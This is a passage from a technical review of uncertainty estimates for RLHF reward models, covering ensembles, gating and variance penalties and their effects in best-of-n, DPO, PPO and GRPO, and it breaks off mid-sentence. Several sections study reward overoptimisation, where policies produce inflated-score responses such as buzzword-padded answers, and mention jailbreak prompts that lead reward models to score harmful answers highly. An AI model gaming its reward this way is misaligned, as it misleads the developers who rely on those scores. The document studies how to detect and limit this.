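Human votes are too noisy to show exactly how wrong a prediction is. If 60 percent of annotators would prefer a summary, a single vote can't show that a prediction of 60 percent is better than one of 75 percent. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving therefore replaced the annotators with a reward model trained on a full dataset of human comparisons between summaries. They treated its probabilities as the truth and drew new labels from them. They then trained ensembles on part of the data and checked whether the members disagreed most on the pairs where the ensemble's prediction was furthest from the true probability.

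The rank correlation between disagreement and error was about 0.25 with three models in the ensemble and 0.36 at best, with 42. Gleave and Irving call this weak, since it explains at most 13 percent of the variance in error. A gate based on disagreement could still help. If disagreement and error behaved like two normal variables with a correlation of 0.36, dropping the more uncertain half of the pairs would remove about three-quarters of the largest tenth of errors, compared with half if the pairs were dropped at random.

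The ensembles' average predictions were still well calibrated. In the podcast interview *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving* (AXRP, 2022), Irving explained that the ensembles were well calibrated for total uncertainty but failed to separate out the epistemic part. He and Gleave had wanted to use the ensembles to choose which comparisons people should label. From each batch of 16 random pairs, they picked the one on which the ensemble's members disagreed most, until they had 4,096 pairs. Reward models trained on these pairs were no more accurate than those trained on random ones.

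Ensembles had done better in earlier work on simulated robots and Atari games. Gleave and Irving suspect that the members of their ensemble were too similar because all of them started from one pretrained language model. Disagreement between members can't reveal an error that they all make. Their experiments didn't test this explanation, since they never varied the pretraining, and Irving said in the interview that there could be other reasons. Eisenstein and colleagues later found that shared pretraining limits diversity, which supports the explanation.

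### Does accuracy rise when uncertain predictions are removed?

Lou and colleagues tested this on about 2,000 held-out prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected response. They removed a prompt if the uncertainty of either response was above a threshold, and measured how often the model ranked the remaining pairs correctly. Accuracy rose as they lowered the threshold, both for a single URM, using its summed variances as the uncertainty, and for the ensemble, using its largest reward gap.

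This is direct evidence that the estimates are related to mistakes. It doesn't show that they add information beyond the scores, because an ordinary reward model is also more accurate on pairs whose scores are far apart. Lou and colleagues don't report what happens if one drops the pairs with close scores. In his interview with AXRP, Irving described a case where a plain reward model was enough. GopherCite, a DeepMind system that answers questions with supporting quotations, gave good answers to 67 percent of one set of questions. When it used its reward model to decline a third of the questions, it gave good answers to 80 percent of the rest.

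Lou and colleagues' other check is much weaker. To get responses unlike the training data, they used multiplication problems with random numbers, such as 233 × 6,124. URM predicted wider spreads for these than for ordinary examples, and the three members of the ensemble disagreed more. But the ordinary examples came from the training set, and Lou and colleagues picked ones with consistent scores, on which maximum likelihood would teach a model to predict a narrow spread. The multiplication answers are also bare numbers, unlike the other responses, so an estimator that reacted only to the lack of words would pass. And the three answers printed in the paper's appendix are all correct, so a high score for them would not have been a mistake. The check shows that uncertainty rises on strange inputs, which is necessary for a gate, but it gives little evidence about whether the scores there are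 wrong.

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) ran a better test in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*. Their 8-billion-parameter reward model reads both responses together and predicts the difference between their rewards, so the arbitrary constant never arises. Its uncertainty estimate works much like that of the Bayesian linear head, but applies to the pair as a whole and grows as the pair's embedding moves away from those of the training pairs. Xu and colleagues sent the most uncertain pairs to DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model that reasons before giving a verdict, and compared this with sending the same number of randomly chosen pairs. Their second test set, RM-Bench, includes pairs in which the worse response has the more attractive style.

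| Test set | Pairs sent to DeepSeek-R1 | Accuracy with none sent | Random pairs sent | Uncertain pairs sent | All pairs sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 42.5% | 87.3% | 89.1% | 91.6% | 92.3% |
| RM-Bench | 44.1% | 68.0% | 77.1% | 81.9% | 88.1% |

On RM-Bench, sending 44 percent of the pairs to DeepSeek-R1 gave 69 percent of the possible improvement when the pairs were chosen by uncertainty, and 45 percent when they were chosen at random. So the uncertainty estimate did find mistakes, at least ones that DeepSeek-R1 could correct. But on the hardest third of RM-Bench, where style and quality point in opposite directions, the reward model alone was right 44.9 percent of the time, which is worse than guessing. Routing by uncertainty raised this to 65.3 percent, while using DeepSeek-R1 for every pair raised it to 78.9 percent. The reward model must therefore have been wrong about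 many pairs that were rated as familiar. If a reward model has learned to score a certain style highly, that style will often appear in its training data, so distance from the data is a poor guide to this kind of error.

### Which estimator works best?

Estimators from different papers are hard to compare because the papers use different data and models. *RewardUQ* compares four under the same conditions: an ensemble of 20 small output networks, an ensemble of eight LoRA adapters, Monte Carlo dropout with 20 masks, and a Bayesian linear head. The researchers started from Qwen3, a series of general language models, and Skywork-Reward-V2, a series of Qwen3 models already tuned as reward models on about 26 million comparisons. They trained each estimator on three preference datasets, with about 62,000, 77,000 and 273,000 comparisons, and tested it on RewardBench.

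Each estimator gives a response a reward r and an uncertainty u, which define an interval from r − βu to r + βu. A prediction about which of two responses is better counts as confident if their intervals don't overlap. With β = 2, a prediction based on rewards of 3 and 1 is confident if both uncertainties are 0.4, because the intervals run from 2.2 to 3.8 and from 0.2 to 1.8. If both uncertainties are 0.6, the intervals overlap and the prediction is unconfident. Every prediction is also right or wrong, which gives four groups. Ideally, all the right predictions would be confident and all the wrong ones unconfident.

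*RewardUQ* combines these groups into one ranking score. Let T and F be the shares of predictions that are right and wrong, and let C_T and C_F be the shares that are confident and right, and confident and wrong:

score = C_T / (T + αF) − C_F / (F + αT), with α = 0.2

With α = 0, the score would depend only on how much more often right predictions are confident than wrong ones. A larger α also rewards accuracy, and even α = 0.2 can favour an estimator that is useless for gating. Suppose two models are each right 80 percent of the time. The first is confident in half of its right predictions and a fifth of its wrong ones, so keeping only the confident predictions would raise accuracy from 80 to 91 percent. It scores 0.37. The second is confident in every prediction, so a gate would remove nothing, yet it scores 0.40. With α = 0, the scores would be 0.30 and 0. The researchers acknowledge that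 any such score involves trade-offs, but this one makes it hard to tell better uncertainty estimates from better reward models.

The Bayesian linear head had the highest score in most settings but fell behind the ensemble of output networks on UltraFeedback, the smallest of the three datasets. The choice of starting model mattered more than the choice of estimator. The Bayesian head and the output networks, which both rely on fixed embeddings, did much better from Skywork-Reward-V2, a tuned reward model, than from plain Qwen3, a general language model. From Qwen3, they scored lower than the LoRA ensemble and dropout, which adapt the language model itself. Starting from a tuned reward model raised accuracy, which raises the score by itself, but it also raised the share of predictions that were both confident and right. *RewardUQ* concludes that most earlier studies, which started from general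 language models, could have had better results by starting from a tuned reward model.

Scores improved less and less as the models grew, and the researchers attribute this to overconfidence in larger models. Their evidence is that the share of confident wrong predictions fell more slowly than the share of confident right ones rose. This evidence is weak because wrong predictions are the smaller group and have less room to change. The smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, was also slightly overconfident on the pairs where it gave one response a clear advantage, though most of its predicted probabilities were near 50 percent.

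The four estimators differed less in calibration. The expected calibration error, the average gap between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies, was mostly below 0.1 for all of them. *RewardUQ* also checks the upper and lower limits that the intervals imply for each probability, and the errors there were mostly below 0.04. But this measure counts an error only when the actual frequency falls outside the limits, so limits of 0 and 100 percent for every pair would have no error and would not help find mistakes.

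The researchers ran no best-of-n, DPO or PPO experiments because they wanted to study the estimates apart from everything else that affects training. So their comparison can't show whether a higher-ranked estimator would lead to a better policy. Neither can the tests by Pan and colleagues, who compare estimators by their prediction errors on the least uncertain half of the responses.

### Should disagreement among people count?

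Gating on aleatoric uncertainty can discard responses whose scores are right. Suppose everyone gives one response a 3 on a scale from 0 to 4, while 80 percent of people give another a 4 and 20 percent give it a 1. The second response has an average of 3.4 and a standard deviation of 1.2. A reward model that predicts both sets of ratings perfectly has made no mistake, but a gate that rejects any response with a standard deviation above 1 would discard the second response and keep the first, which people like less on average. A developer might want that result to avoid the 1s, but that is a decision about how to weigh people's interests, not a way to correct the reward model.

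Lou and colleagues reply that the two kinds of uncertainty are hard to tell apart, and that a high value of either means the reward model can't make a reliable prediction. Irving's comments partly support them. He said the distinction is essential for choosing what to label, because asking people about a matter of taste teaches the model little. But he said it isn't essential for simply deciding whether to answer now. If a pair has to be labelled once, and the only concern is whether a random person would agree with the label, it doesn't matter why agreement is unlikely.

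How much harm a mistake does depends on why the reward model is uncertain. If people split evenly over two responses because neither is better overall, ranking them wrongly does little harm. But if the reward model has never seen anything like them, one could be far worse than the other. A gate on total uncertainty may mostly remove pairs of the first kind. In Gleave and Irving's data, aleatoric uncertainty varied widely between pairs and was often large enough to obscure the epistemic part. Xu and colleagues deliberately leave aleatoric uncertainty out of their routing rule, arguing that even a strong judge can't settle a question on which people differ.

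*Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that annotators mostly disagreed for sensible reasons. Some prompts were ambiguous, and each response answered a different reading. People also differed over length, formatting, technical depth and whether a refusal was appropriate. The researchers trained reward models that predict a mean and a variance for each response, and tested how well these could identify pairs on which annotators strongly disagreed. Given one such pair and one on which annotators agreed, the best of these models gave the first pair the higher disagreement score about 62 percent of the time on one dataset and 58 percent on another, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Ordinary reward models did slightly worse than guessing. Predicted variance is therefore only a rough measure even of the disagreement it is meant to represent.

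URM may be poor at predicting disagreement between annotators, because Lou and colleagues trained it on the public version of HelpSteer 2, which leaves out the examples with the most disagreement. As the previous section explained, URM's predicted spread also includes the model's own errors. This may be why removing responses with a wide spread raised accuracy in their test. If so, the gate works to the extent that the spread reflects those errors and not just aleatoric uncertainty.

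*Diverging Preferences* does suggest removing divisive pairs from training or treating them separately, but for a different reason. A policy trained on these pairs learns the majority's preferences as if everyone shared them.

### Does calibration survive optimisation?

All the tests so far used fixed sets of responses, but optimisation favours the highest-scoring responses that pass the gate. Suppose 1 percent of the responses that pass have badly inflated scores, higher than all the others. On a random sample of accepted responses, the gate would look 99 percent reliable. But the highest-scoring of 100 accepted responses would be an inflated one 63 percent of the time, because that is the chance that 100 random draws include at least one inflated response.

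Formal guarantees don't remove this problem. *SCOPE* (2026) describes a method in which a language-model judge declines to compare uncertain pairs, with a guaranteed limit on the error rate among the comparisons it does make. Like the guarantee for Pan and colleagues' conformal intervals, this one requires exchangeability, and optimisation breaks that condition.

Calibration can also fail without any optimisation, because a different model wrote the responses. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) studied process reward models, which estimate from a partial solution how likely a language model is to reach the right answer. These estimates tend to be too high for weaker language models, since the reward model doesn't take into account which one is solving the problem.

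Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) measured calibration during policy training in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*. They tested a judge built by their own company, FuturixAI, which gives the probability that an answer to a maths problem is correct. They calibrated it once, on 1,024 answers written by four other models, and then used it to train a 1.7-billion-parameter policy with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that scores each response relative to others for the same prompt. Because the problems had known answers, they could check all 25,600 responses the policy produced over 100 steps. The expected calibration error was 0.074. The judge's average probability stayed 4 to 6 percentage points below the policy's actual accuracy throughout, so the policy had not learned to inflate the judge's probabilities.

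This is encouraging, but 100 steps is a short run, and judging whether a maths answer is correct is a much narrower task than predicting whether people would like a response. The judge was also overconfident on harder problems. When Agnihotri and Kapoor trained only on 1,758 problems that the policy usually got wrong, the judge gave answers an average 28 percent probability of being correct, but only 17 percent were. The share of wrong answers it accepted as correct stayed at 9 to 10 percent during training, which suggests that the harder problems, rather than optimisation, caused the overconfidence. The judge still ranked right answers above wrong ones 89 percent of the time. This kind of overconfidence would have little effect on a gate that removes a fixed share of the most doubtful answers, but a gate with a fixed probability threshold would let through more wrong answers than its calibration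 implied.

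## How does an uncertainty estimate become a filter or a penalty?

When a reward model gives each response a score and an uncertainty estimate, a developer needs a rule for combining them. A rule can reject responses with uncertain scores, lower their scores, or reduce their influence on training. Two rules can rank responses differently even when they use the same estimates, and the same rule can have different effects in best-of-n, DPO and PPO.

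### The rules

Suppose an ensemble of ten reward models scores two responses to one prompt, with the arbitrary constants already removed. Eight members give response A a score of 2 and the other two give it −3. A's scores have a mean of 1, a variance of 4 and a standard deviation of 2. All ten members give response B a score of 0.5, so its variance is 0.

A gate excludes responses whose rewards are too uncertain and ranks the rest by their mean scores. With a fixed threshold, the number of exclusions varies. If every candidate in best-of-n exceeds the threshold, the developer needs a fallback, such as returning the least uncertain response. A gate can instead keep a fixed share, such as the least uncertain half. This always leaves some responses, but it removes half even when the reward model scores every response correctly. It can also remove whole subjects. If half the prompts are about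 maths and uncertainty is higher for all of them than for the other prompts, keeping the least uncertain half removes all the maths.

Worst-case optimisation uses the lowest score in the ensemble. Coste and colleagues argue that this prevents overoptimisation as long as at least one member doesn't overrate the response. The method has no setting to tune, but a good response gets a low score if even one member underrates it.

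Other rules subtract a penalty from the mean. Coste and colleagues subtract a multiple of the variance, r̄ − λu², while Zhang and colleagues subtract a multiple of the standard deviation, r̄ − c·u. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) derives the penalty from a chosen error rate, which makes the result a lower confidence bound on the reward. For a normal distribution and a 5 percent error rate, c is 1.64. The paper proves that when best-of-n uses this bound, its shortfall from the ideal choice shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so four times as much data halves the shortfall. The proof assumes that the paper's statistical model of preferences is correct.

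A low quantile of the reward distribution can also serve as a cautious score. Down-weighting leaves the score alone and multiplies the response's effect on training by a number between 0 and 1. It doesn't choose between responses, so it has no row in this table:

| Rule | Value of A | Value of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 | 0.5 | A |
| Median | 2 | 0.5 | A |
| Gate: standard deviation at most 3 | 1 | 0.5 | A |
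| Gate: standard deviation at most 1 | excluded | 0.5 | B |
| Keep the less uncertain half | excluded | 0.5 | B |
| Worst case | −3 | 0.5 | B |
| Mean minus 0.1 × variance | 0.6 | 0.5 | A |
| Mean minus 0.5 × variance | −1 | 0.5 | B |
| Mean minus 1 × standard deviation | −1 | 0.5 | B |
| 10 percent quantile | −3 | 0.5 | B |
| 25 percent quantile | 2 | 0.5 | A |

The median, which Eisenstein and colleagues included in their experiments, gives A an even higher score than the mean does, because the two low scores don't pull it down. It protects against overrating by a minority of members, but not by a majority. Under the quantile rule, A's score jumps from −3 at any level below 20 percent to 2 at any level above it.

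If A really had an 80 percent chance of being worth 2 and a 20 percent chance of being worth −3, it would be the better choice on average. One reason to prefer B is that optimisation selects for inflated scores, so the eight high scores may have more than a 20 percent chance of being wrong. Another is that a very bad answer may do more harm than a very good one does good.

*Distributional Preference Learning (2023)* gives an example of the second reason. Half of its training comparisons recorded which response was more helpful and half recorded which was less harmful, but the reward model's input didn't show which standard applied. A harmful answer to a dangerous request can therefore get a wide reward distribution, because it is good by one standard and bad by the other. On jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving harmful answers, an ordinary reward model scored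 the harmful answer above a safe one 25 percent of the time. A model that predicted a probability for each of several possible scores did so 32 percent of the time when it ranked answers by their means, but only 13 percent with a risk-averse rule. Its accuracy on ordinary helpfulness questions stayed at 66 percent. For a model that predicted a mean and a variance, the risk-averse rule cut the rate from 30.5 to 20.3 percent and lowered accuracy by two points.

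### What the policy learns

In best-of-n, only the order of the candidates' final scores matters. A filter removes a candidate, and a large enough penalty has the same effect. Neither changes the policy, which remains just as likely to generate responses with uncertain rewards.

In iterative DPO, a gate and a penalty can have very different effects on what the policy learns. Suppose the reward model gives response A a higher mean score than response B but is less certain about A. Ranking by mean score makes A the chosen response, and the policy learns to prefer it. If a gate removes the pair, the policy learns nothing from it. A penalty applied before the ranking can make B the chosen response, so the policy learns to prefer B. This helps if A's score is inflated, but it treats uncertainty about A as evidence that A is bad. Lou and colleagues use a gate for iterative DPO and keep the less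 uncertain half of the pairs.

A penalty can also go into the DPO loss itself. *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* (Houliston, Pace and colleagues, 2024) subtracts the uncertainty u from the reward in the objective that DPO shares with PPO, then repeats the derivation. This changes the loss from −log σ(g) to −log σ(g + u⁺ − u⁻), where g is the gap between the two responses' implicit rewards, τ log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ), and u⁺ and u⁻ are the uncertainties of the chosen and rejected responses. The pair's weight in the gradient becomes σ(−g − u⁺ + u⁻). At the start of training, when g is 0, the weight is 0.5 if neither response is uncertain, 0.12 if u⁺ is 2 and u⁻ is 0, and 0.88 if those values are reversed. The policy therefore learns less from an uncertain chosen response and moves further away from an uncertain rejected one.

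But if both uncertainties are 2, they cancel and the weight is 0.5 again. The penalty then has no effect on this pair, even though a gate would probably remove it first. Houliston and colleagues also derive a version that adds the two uncertainties, which cuts this pair's weight to 0.02.

Their main method avoids the cancellation differently, by multiplying each reward by e^(−u/T), where T is a temperature that sets the strength of the penalty. This shrinks the reward towards zero, which lowers it only if it is positive. If the factor is one half, a doubtful response with a reward of −2 gets −1, so its uncertainty raises its score. Since comparisons don't fix the zero point of the rewards, whether the method penalises a response can depend on an arbitrary constant. In the loss, the factor also becomes e^(u/T), which multiplies the policy's log-probability ratios. This limits how much the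 policy eventually learns from a doubtful pair, but makes its first update larger. When both uncertainties equal T, the policy needs to change only 37 percent as much to satisfy the loss, but its first update on the pair is 2.7 times as large.

In PPO, a penalty can teach the policy to avoid uncertain responses. If the value function predicts a reward of 1 and a response scores 3, PPO makes that response more probable. A penalty of 4 lowers its reward to −1, below the prediction, so PPO makes it less probable instead. Giving the response a weight of 0 would only remove its direct effect on the policy. Lou and colleagues penalise every response above an uncertainty threshold in PPO, but they don't state the size of the penalty, and a small one may only slow the policy's move towards a doubtful response.

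Training the policy to avoid answers with uncertain rewards can make it write fewer unusual but excellent answers. It also favours whatever makes the uncertainty estimate low, including mistakes that all the reward models share. Giving answers with uncertain rewards a weight near zero avoids teaching the policy that they are bad, but nothing then discourages the policy from writing them, so it may keep generating responses from which it learns little.

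### Down-weighting in GRPO

GRPO gives each response an advantage, (rᵢ − μ)/σ, where rᵢ is the response's score and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores in its group. Training makes a response with a positive advantage more probable. Pan and colleagues describe four answers to a request for a brief, practical tip. A good short answer scores 8, but a long one full of buzzwords scores 20 and raises the group's mean to 9. The long answer gets an advantage of 1.66 and the good one gets −0.15, so GRPO makes the good answer less probable.

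To correct this, they treat the reward model's uncertainty about each response as noise with variance vᵢ. They subtract the average noise variance from the group's total variance, and what remains, S², estimates how much the responses really differ. The new advantage is

S² / (S² + vᵢ) · (rᵢ − μ) / S

The first factor is the weight. It is close to 1 if the noise is small compared with the real differences, and close to 0 if the noise is much larger.

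This corrects only part of the problem, because μ still includes the inflated score. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 10 for the long answer and 1 for each of the others. The long answer's advantage falls from 1.66 to about 0.40, but the good answer's also falls, from −0.15 to about −0.22. This happens because the good answer's score is still below the mean, its weight is near 1, and the formula now divides by the smaller number S. Excluding the long answer from the mean, or giving it less weight there, would make the good answer's advantage positive.

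A single very noisy response can also bring every advantage in its group close to zero. This would happen to all four advantages if the long answer's noise had a standard deviation of 14, because the average noise variance would exceed the group's total variance and S² would be almost zero. The formula makes this more likely because it overstates the noise variance by a factor of four. Pan and colleagues get the standard deviation by dividing the full width of their 90 percent interval by 1.64, but for a normal distribution the full width is 3.29 standard deviations.

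### One formula for several penalties

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive the mean, the worst case and the variance penalty from a single formula. Let p be the distribution of a response's possible rewards, for example the ten ensemble scores with equal probability. An imaginary adversary may replace p with a less favourable distribution Q, but has to pay β for each unit of KL divergence between them. The effective reward is the lowest total that the adversary can achieve:

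r̃ = min over Q of { E_Q[r] + β · KL(Q from p) }

To find the minimum, set the derivative with respect to each Q(r) to zero, while requiring that the probabilities add up to 1. This gives

Q(r) = p(r) · e^(−r/β) / C, where C = E_p[ e^(−r/β) ]

The adversary moves probability towards the low rewards, and moves more of it when β is small. The logarithm of Q(r)/p(r) is −r/β − log C. Averaging this over Q and multiplying by β gives the adversary's cost, −E_Q[r] − β log C. Adding the average reward E_Q[r] cancels the first term and leaves

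r̃ = −β log E_p[ e^(−r/β) ]

When β is very large, changing the distribution costs too much, so Q stays equal to p and r̃ is the mean. As β approaches zero, the adversary can put all the probability on the lowest reward, and r̃ becomes the worst case. If p is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², E_p[ e^(−r/β) ] equals exp( −μ/β + σ²/(2β²) ), and the effective reward is

r̃ = μ − σ²/(2β)

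This is the variance penalty of Coste and colleagues with λ = 1/(2β). Hahami and colleagues also reverse both minus signs in the general formula, which turns the penalty into a bonus for uncertainty.

Response A shows how much the assumption of a normal distribution matters:

| β | Probability the adversary gives to −3 | Effective reward of A | Value from the normal formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 20% | 1 | 1 |
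| 10 | 29% | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 97% | −1.42 | −1 |
| 0.25 | nearly 100% | −2.60 | −7 |

Response B has no spread, so its effective reward is 0.5 at every β. A has the higher effective reward when β is above about 4.8 under the exact formula, and above 4 under the normal formula. At β = 1, the normal formula penalizes A too little, because A's low scores lie much further from the mean than its high ones. At β = 0.25, it gives A an effective reward of −7, although no member scored A below −3.

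A variance penalty can even reject the response that every member scores highest. Suppose eight members give response C a score of 5 and two give it 10. Its mean is 6 and its variance is 4, the same as A's. With β = 0.25, the normal formula gives C −2, which is below B's 0.5. The exact formula gives C 5.06, because the effective reward cannot fall below the lowest score.

A gate that allows a standard deviation of at most 1 would also exclude C, even though no value of β in the exact formula makes C lose to B. A hard gate is therefore not a special case of the formula. The formula accounts for how low the rewards might be, while the gate depends only on their spread.

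Hahami and colleagues suggest setting β equal to τ, the coefficient of PPO's KL penalty in the earlier formulas, so that the uncertainty penalty needs no separate tuning. They acknowledge that the two coefficients serve different purposes and need not be equal, and values from practice suggest that they often shouldn't be. Coste and colleagues used a KL coefficient of 0.01 in many of their PPO runs, which would make λ equal to 50, but they report a PPO run with a λ of 0.1. With λ = 50, the normal formula would give response A a value of −199, while the exact formula would give it −2.98, almost the same as the worst case. Hahami and colleagues say that a separately tuned λ may be compensating for poorly calibrated uncertainty.

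Dorka uses a closely related rule. The reward for a response is the average of −e^(−λr) over its predicted quantiles, where λ corresponds to 1/β. This uses all the quantiles but gives the low ones more influence, although Hahami and colleagues describe it as optimising the lower quantiles. Dorka's reward equals −e^(−r̃/β), so it ranks responses exactly as the effective reward r̃ does and would make the same choice in best-of-n. The two differ in reinforcement learning, where the size of the reward matters. With β = 1, raising a response's effective reward from −3 to −1 increases Dorka's reward by 17.4, while raising it from 3 to 5 adds only 0.04. Training therefore pushes the policy strongly to fix terrible answers and hardly at all to improve good ones.

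### Estimates from a few members

Hahami and colleagues recommend the normal formula as a default, even though the exact one is more general. Ensembles usually have between three and ten members, too few to estimate a distribution's shape in detail. Even the variance is hard to estimate. If the scores are normally distributed, the standard error of the estimated variance, as a fraction of the true value, is √(2/(K − 1)) for K members. This is 71 percent for five members and 32 percent for 20. With a true variance of 4 and λ = 0.5, the penalty should be 2, but the estimate from five members would often range from 0.6 to 3.4.

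The exact formula's estimates are also too high on average when the ensemble is small. If each reward model independently has a 20 percent chance of giving A a score of −3, about a third of five-member ensembles will contain no such model. In those ensembles, all five members give A a score of 2, so the uncertainty is zero and every rule in the first table picks A.

Selection makes these errors worse because the penalty is itself subject to the optimiser's curse. Among many candidates with similar scores, the one with the highest penalised reward is often one whose uncertainty the ensemble has underestimated.

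Papers also calculate the variance differently. Coste and colleagues divide the sum of squared deviations by the number of ensemble members, and Hahami and colleagues divide it by one less than that number. With five members, the second method makes both the variance and the penalty at the same λ 25 percent larger.

### Thresholds depend on the scale of the scores

Doubling every score in an ensemble can change which response has the highest penalised reward, even though the ranking by mean score stays the same. With λ = 0.1, suppose response A has a penalised reward of 0.6 and response B has 0.5. If all the scores double, A's mean rises from 1 to 2 and its variance from 4 to 16, so its penalised reward falls to 0.4. B's rises to 1, which puts B ahead. A would also pass a gate that allows a variance of at most 5 before the doubling, but fail it afterwards.

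Subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation avoids this, because the mean and the penalty both double. Keeping a fixed share of the responses also avoids it. The effective reward ranks the responses the same way only if β doubles too. Thresholds such as the 10, 30 and 50 that Lou and colleagues tried in PPO therefore can't be reused with another reward model without checking its scale.

Ensemble members can also differ in scale. If one member's scores are spread ten times as widely as the others', it will account for most of the variance and often supply the lowest score. Centring the scores removes the arbitrary constants but doesn't correct the difference in scale. *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context (2024)* makes its reward values comparable before taking a low quantile.

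The uncertainty may be on a different scale from the reward, too. *From Curiosity to Caution* measures uncertainty by a network's prediction error, which doesn't share a unit with the reward, so it rescales both to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 on a separate set of responses before subtracting the uncertainty from the reward. In DPO, the reward scale also changes during training, because the policy's implicit rewards start at zero. Houliston and colleagues keep a running average of these rewards and adjust the penalty after every batch to keep it at a chosen percentage of their average size.

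Rescaling can create problems. If the uncertainty estimates are almost equal for every response in the separate set, setting their variance to 1 turns tiny differences into large penalties. Rescaling only once, before PPO or iterative DPO begins, can also cause trouble because the policy's later responses may be much less like the reward model's training data. A threshold that excluded a tenth of the responses at the start could then exclude most of them.

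## What happened when one uncertainty-aware reward model was tried in all three uses?

The February 2025 revision of Lou and colleagues' October 2024 paper tests URM in best-of-n sampling, iterative DPO and PPO. The best-of-n experiment didn't use the uncertainty estimate. In DPO and PPO, policies did better when training excluded or penalised uncertain responses than when it used every score, but missing controls make it hard to tell how much of that gain came from the uncertainty estimate.

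All three experiments measured win rates on AlpacaEval, a public set of 805 mostly everyday instructions. GPT-4 compares two responses to each instruction, and the win rate is the share of instructions for which it picks the tested model's response. In these experiments, URM combined its attribute scores with fixed weights, without the gating layer.

| | Best-of-n | Iterative DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
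| Policy | Llama3-8B-Instruct | Supervised fine-tuned model | Supervised fine-tuned model |
| Opponent | Answers by text-davinci-003 | The policy before DPO | The policy before PPO |
| Role of uncertainty | None | Removes the more uncertain half of the pairs | Excludes or penalises responses above a threshold |
| Result without it | Win rate rises with n | Much worse, with degeneration | 60.2% win rate |
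| Result with it | Not tested | Better than the recommended reward model | Higher win rate, best at a threshold of 50 |

The opponents differ, and so do the instructions to the judge, so the best-of-n win rates can't be compared with the others.

### Best-of-n sampling

Llama3-8B-Instruct, a chat model that Meta released in 2024, generated n responses to each instruction, and either URM or the three-model ensemble, URME, picked one. GPT-4 then compared the pick with a reference answer by text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from 2022. The win rate rose with n for both.

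This shows that the reward models can recognise better responses, as any decent reward model should. To test a gate, Lou and colleagues would have needed to choose from the same n responses with and without it, and compare the two picks.

The old reference answers are also a poor baseline for such a test. Suppose a response with an inflated score is mediocre but still better than the 2022 answer. Replacing it with an excellent response would matter to the user, but both would count as wins in the win rate. Comparing the gated pick directly with the ungated one would avoid this problem.

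Lou and colleagues listed the reference answer first in the judge's prompt and asked for the ranking that most humans would give. Language-model judges often favour the answer in one position. Lou and colleagues write that they swapped the positions and judged twice, but their appendix describes the swap only for the DPO and PPO experiments. If they didn't swap for best-of-n, the win rates may all be somewhat too high or too low, though a fixed bias wouldn't by itself make them rise with n.

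### Iterative DPO

For the training experiments, Lou and colleagues used OpenRLHF, an open-source library for training language models with human feedback, with its default settings unless they stated otherwise. They started from the library's recommended supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model, which had learned to imitate example answers but had not yet been trained against a reward model.

Each round used 8,000 prompts, and there were three versions of the experiment:

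- the recommended reward model, with all its pairs
- URM, with all its pairs
- URM, with only the less uncertain half of its pairs

URM with all its pairs did much worse than the other two, and Lou and colleagues report that the policy degenerated. With the filter, URM beat the recommended reward model.

GPT-4 compared each trained policy with the SFT model by scoring both responses from 1 to 5 on understanding of the user's intent, helpfulness, quality of language and safety. It then scored them again in the opposite order, and the response with the higher average won. Swapping the order removes a preference for the first or second response, but not for a particular style. For example, the prompt has an instruction to ignore length, but its definition of good language includes "full" content, which could favor longer responses.

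The filter's effect looks large, but the filter also halved the amount of training. A published OpenRLHF recipe for iterative DPO updates the policy once for every 256 pairs. At that batch size, going from 8,000 pairs to 4,000 cuts the updates per round from about 31 to about 16. If the policy got worse because it trained for too long against a flawed reward model, removing half the pairs at random might also have helped.

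Gao and colleagues' PPO curve, d(α − β log d), which also fits DPO, shows how much this could matter. Suppose training continues until the gain in quality has fallen back to zero, at a distance D from the starting policy. Stopping at half that distance would have kept a gain of 0.35βD, which is 94 percent of the curve's maximum of 0.37βD. Halving the number of updates need not halve the distance, but in principle a filter could turn a failed run into a good one without identifying any wrong pairs.

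Lou and colleagues don't report training on a random half of the pairs, which would be the obvious control. Training on the *more* uncertain half would be even more informative. The more and less uncertain halves would give the same number of updates, so if one improved the policy and the other ruined it, the uncertainty estimate would have to be the reason. A third control would train on the half with the largest gaps between chosen and rejected scores, which needs no uncertainty estimate.

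The win over the recommended reward model is harder to explain by shorter training alone. The policy must have learned something useful from URM's remaining pairs. But URM may simply have been the better reward model over a short run, and the recommended one might also have done better with half its pairs.

The filter may also have removed a particular kind of mistake. Suppose URM ranked 55 percent of all pairs correctly, and 70 percent of the half that remained after filtering. It must then have ranked only 40 percent of the removed pairs correctly, which is worse than guessing. Random rankings would mostly push the policy in directions that cancel out, so wrong rankings probably ruin a policy only when many of them favour the same fault, such as repetition or padding. For the filter to remove those rankings, URM's predicted spread would have to be high for responses with that fault. This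 is possible, but confirming it would require examples of the removed pairs.

Anyone repeating the experiment would also have to decide how to measure a pair's uncertainty, because the DPO description omits how URM's values for the two responses are combined. In their earlier accuracy test, Lou and colleagues removed a pair if either response was too uncertain. Adding the two values instead could keep a pair with one very uncertain response if the other's uncertainty was very low.

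### PPO

The PPO experiment also started from the SFT model and used uncertainty thresholds of 0, 10, 30, 50 and infinity. With an infinite threshold, no response counted as too uncertain, and the trained policy beat the SFT model on 60.2 percent of the instructions. Thresholds of 10, 30 and 50 all gave higher win rates, and 50 gave the highest.

Lou and colleagues attribute the 60.2 percent win rate to unreliable rewards and compare it with the failure in DPO. But a policy that wins 60.2 percent of comparisons can lose at most 39.8 percent, so PPO improved the policy even without using uncertainty. Since the same approach to scoring ruined a policy in DPO, a poor match between the reward model and the policy can't be the whole explanation. The training method or the amount of training must also have mattered.

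It isn't clear what PPO did with a response above the threshold. Lou and colleagues write that they penalised it, so that the policy would learn to avoid such responses. The caption to their results, however, explains that a threshold of 0 means no training, because no data fall below it. That fits some methods better than others:

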